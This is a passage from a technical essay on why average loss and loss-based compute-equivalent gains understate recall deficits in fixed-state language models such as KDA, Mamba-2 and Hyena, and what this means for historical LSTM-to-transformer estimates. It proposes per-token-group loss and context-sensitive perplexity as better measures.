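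It is harder to reconcile the theory with the finding that allowing Gated DeltaNet to swap stored values improved its state tracking but left its scaling curve almost unchanged. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that some other property of Gated DeltaNet, such as more stable training, may explain part of its advantage. Hybrids built with Mamba-2, which is less expressive than Gated DeltaNet, scaled worse, which supports the theory. At 1 billion parameters, the Mamba-2 hybrid scored 0.698 bits per byte on benchmark answers (lower is better), compared with 0.682 for the transformer and 0.669 for the Gated DeltaNet hybrid.

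Even if the theory is right, it doesn't make loss a sufficient measure, because it assumes that an architecture's ability to express a task is unrelated to how common the task is. If the hard tasks are mostly rare, improving performance on them will barely lower the loss. AR-hits at a distance of 512 tokens or more are 0.3% of the tokens in Lindqvist and Orvieto's test text, so KDA's deficit of 0.33 nats on them adds only 0.001 nats to the average.

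### Whether more compute or different training removes the difference

In its weak form, the claim that no amount of compute removes the difference means that no single increase in compute equalises every skill. This holds whenever two skills have different CEGs. Hyena needed about 1.3 times the transformer's compute to match its overall loss but roughly 10 times to match it on AR-hits. The smaller increase therefore leaves Hyena worse at recall, while the larger one makes it much better at everything else.

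The strong form of the argument is that no amount of compute lets a fixed-state model match the transformer's recall. This is true only if the model's memory stays the same size and the text exceeds its capacity. Larger models usually have larger memories, and most of the measured gaps occur in texts well within capacity.

A more serious objection is that the recall gap may depend on training. If a few changes to the loss function or the training text can restore much of the missing recall, the gap reflects the training recipe as much as the architecture. Recall training helped KDA a great deal, but against a transformer with the same training, KDA kept about two thirds of its deficit on distant AR-hits.

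These training changes also strengthen the case against relying on loss. They raised KDA's overall loss by 0.054 nats. An ordinary KDA could reach that higher loss with 63% of the compute, assuming the simple power law with an exponent of 0.05. The retrained model therefore has a loss-based CEG of 0.63 relative to the ordinary one. A developer who chose training methods by loss would reject this one, even though it makes the model much better at recall.

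### Gains that cancel out

When two models have the same loss and one is worse at recall, that model must be better at predicting other tokens. The equal losses are then a fair summary of average prediction, because the two differences cancel. Whether the newer model counts as progress, and so whether a loss-based CEG leaves progress out, depends on how much each kind of token matters.

For KDA and the transformer, the break-even point is easy to calculate. KDA is 0.12 nats worse on AR-hits and 0.02 nats better on other tokens, so the two models tie if AR-hits have a weight w such that

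0.12 w = 0.02 (1 − w)

This gives w = 14%, or roughly 11% to 17% allowing for rounding in the 0.02. AR-hits make up 1.7% of the text, so someone would have to weight them at about eight times their frequency before preferring the transformer. That weight seems reasonable for an assistant that works mainly with code or long documents, but less so for one that mostly answers short questions from memory.

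Gundlach and colleagues found that some changes to models, such as a simpler way of normalising the numbers inside a network, save little compute but make training more reliable, while others reduce running time without changing the number of operations. They suggest describing progress along several dimensions, including stability, capability and the cost of running a model. Low running cost is often the main attraction of fixed-state models, but a CEG based on training compute doesn't measure it.

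### The direction of bias in LSTM estimates

Historical estimates of the gain from LSTMs to transformers are based on loss, so the same questions apply to them. Some of these estimates are probably too low because the test texts were short. Suppose an LSTM equals a transformer on the first 100 tokens and is 0.2 nats worse on every later token. Its average deficit is 0.044 nats on texts of 128 tokens, the length that Gundlach and colleagues used, and 0.18 nats on texts of 1,024 tokens. If the transformer's loss is 3.5 nats and the exponent is 0.05, the estimated gain is 1.3× on the short texts and 2.7× on the long ones.

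Other choices raise the estimates. For example, Gundlach and colleagues gave their LSTMs a short training signal and limited tuning, and the tokenizers changed in the older results that Ho and colleagues collected.

Ho and colleagues also excluded models with a cache or retrieval mechanism because they expected such models to scale differently. An LSTM with a cache can copy distant words that an ordinary LSTM has effectively lost, so excluding these models probably made LSTMs look weaker. Transformers with a cache or retrieval mechanism were excluded too, so the overall effect is hard to judge.

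The training data could bias Ho and colleagues' estimate in either direction. Many early models were trained only on the training portion of the benchmark, while later ones were trained on large general text collections that sometimes lacked Wikipedia. They cite a 1.3-billion-parameter model whose perplexity on Wikipedia articles fell from 8.27 to 5.59 when its training set, kept at the same size, included Wikipedia and other high-quality text. This lowers the loss by 19%, about four times the 4.6% reduction they attribute to the transformer architecture. They expect such large differences to affect only a few of the models they studied.

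It is unclear whether the published figures overstate or understate the gain in average loss. They almost certainly understate the gains in recall and copying, because an average gives little weight to the tokens on which LSTMs did worst. They overstate the gain in state tracking, because LSTMs can learn some of these tasks from far fewer examples than transformers need.

### Better measures of loss

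Testing on longer texts is the simplest improvement. It gives more weight to late tokens, where fixed-state models tend to fall behind, and would correct much of the problem with 128-token comparisons. But tokens that need recall remain a small share of a long text. TTT-E2E had a lower loss than a transformer at every position up to 128,000 tokens and still failed to retrieve a hidden pass-key 94% of the time.

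The loss also depends on the choice of text. Merrill and colleagues average it over 11 collections, including books, scientific papers, Reddit posts and computer code. Code often repeats names, so increasing its share in the average would give recall more weight. The result would still be a single number, and a model could make up for weak recall with better predictions elsewhere.

Reporting loss separately for groups of tokens prevents such gains from hiding a deficit. It needs no new training runs, and even small groups can give precise results. The test by Lindqvist and Orvieto contained about 46,000 distant AR-hits. If the per-token difference in loss between two models had a standard deviation of 2 nats, the standard error of the average would be about 0.01 nats, far below the gap of 0.33. The real error is somewhat larger because tokens in the same document aren't independent. With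 a series of models of different sizes, researchers could also calculate a CEG for each group.

This method is limited because someone has to choose the groups beforehand, and a rule such as the one for AR-hits misses synonyms and ideas.

*What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-Context Language Modeling?* (Fang et al., 2025) uses a context-sensitive perplexity that selects the relevant tokens automatically. It covers only tokens that are much easier to predict from the full context than from the recent part alone. These can include a word that depends on an earlier topic, even if no phrase repeats. The paper also introduced LongCE, the weighting method that Lindqvist and Orvieto adapted for training, which relies on the same comparison.

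The result depends on which model selects the tokens. Suppose a distant cue raises a transformer's probability for the right token from 0.1 to 0.5, while a fixed-state model gives it 0.1 with or without the cue. If each model selects its own tokens, this token is scored for the transformer but not for the fixed-state model, so the fixed-state model's failure doesn't affect its score. A fair comparison needs one list of tokens for all models, preferably selected by a separate model that is good at using long contexts. The list will still omit any token whose cue that model can't use.

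Tests in which a model has to write a complete answer are still needed alongside these measures. Even after recall training, KDA often failed to produce a whole hidden answer, although it predicted nearly every token when given the correct previous ones. Loss by token group can therefore show that a model has become better at retrieving individual tokens even if it still often fails to generate the whole answer from its own previous tokens.
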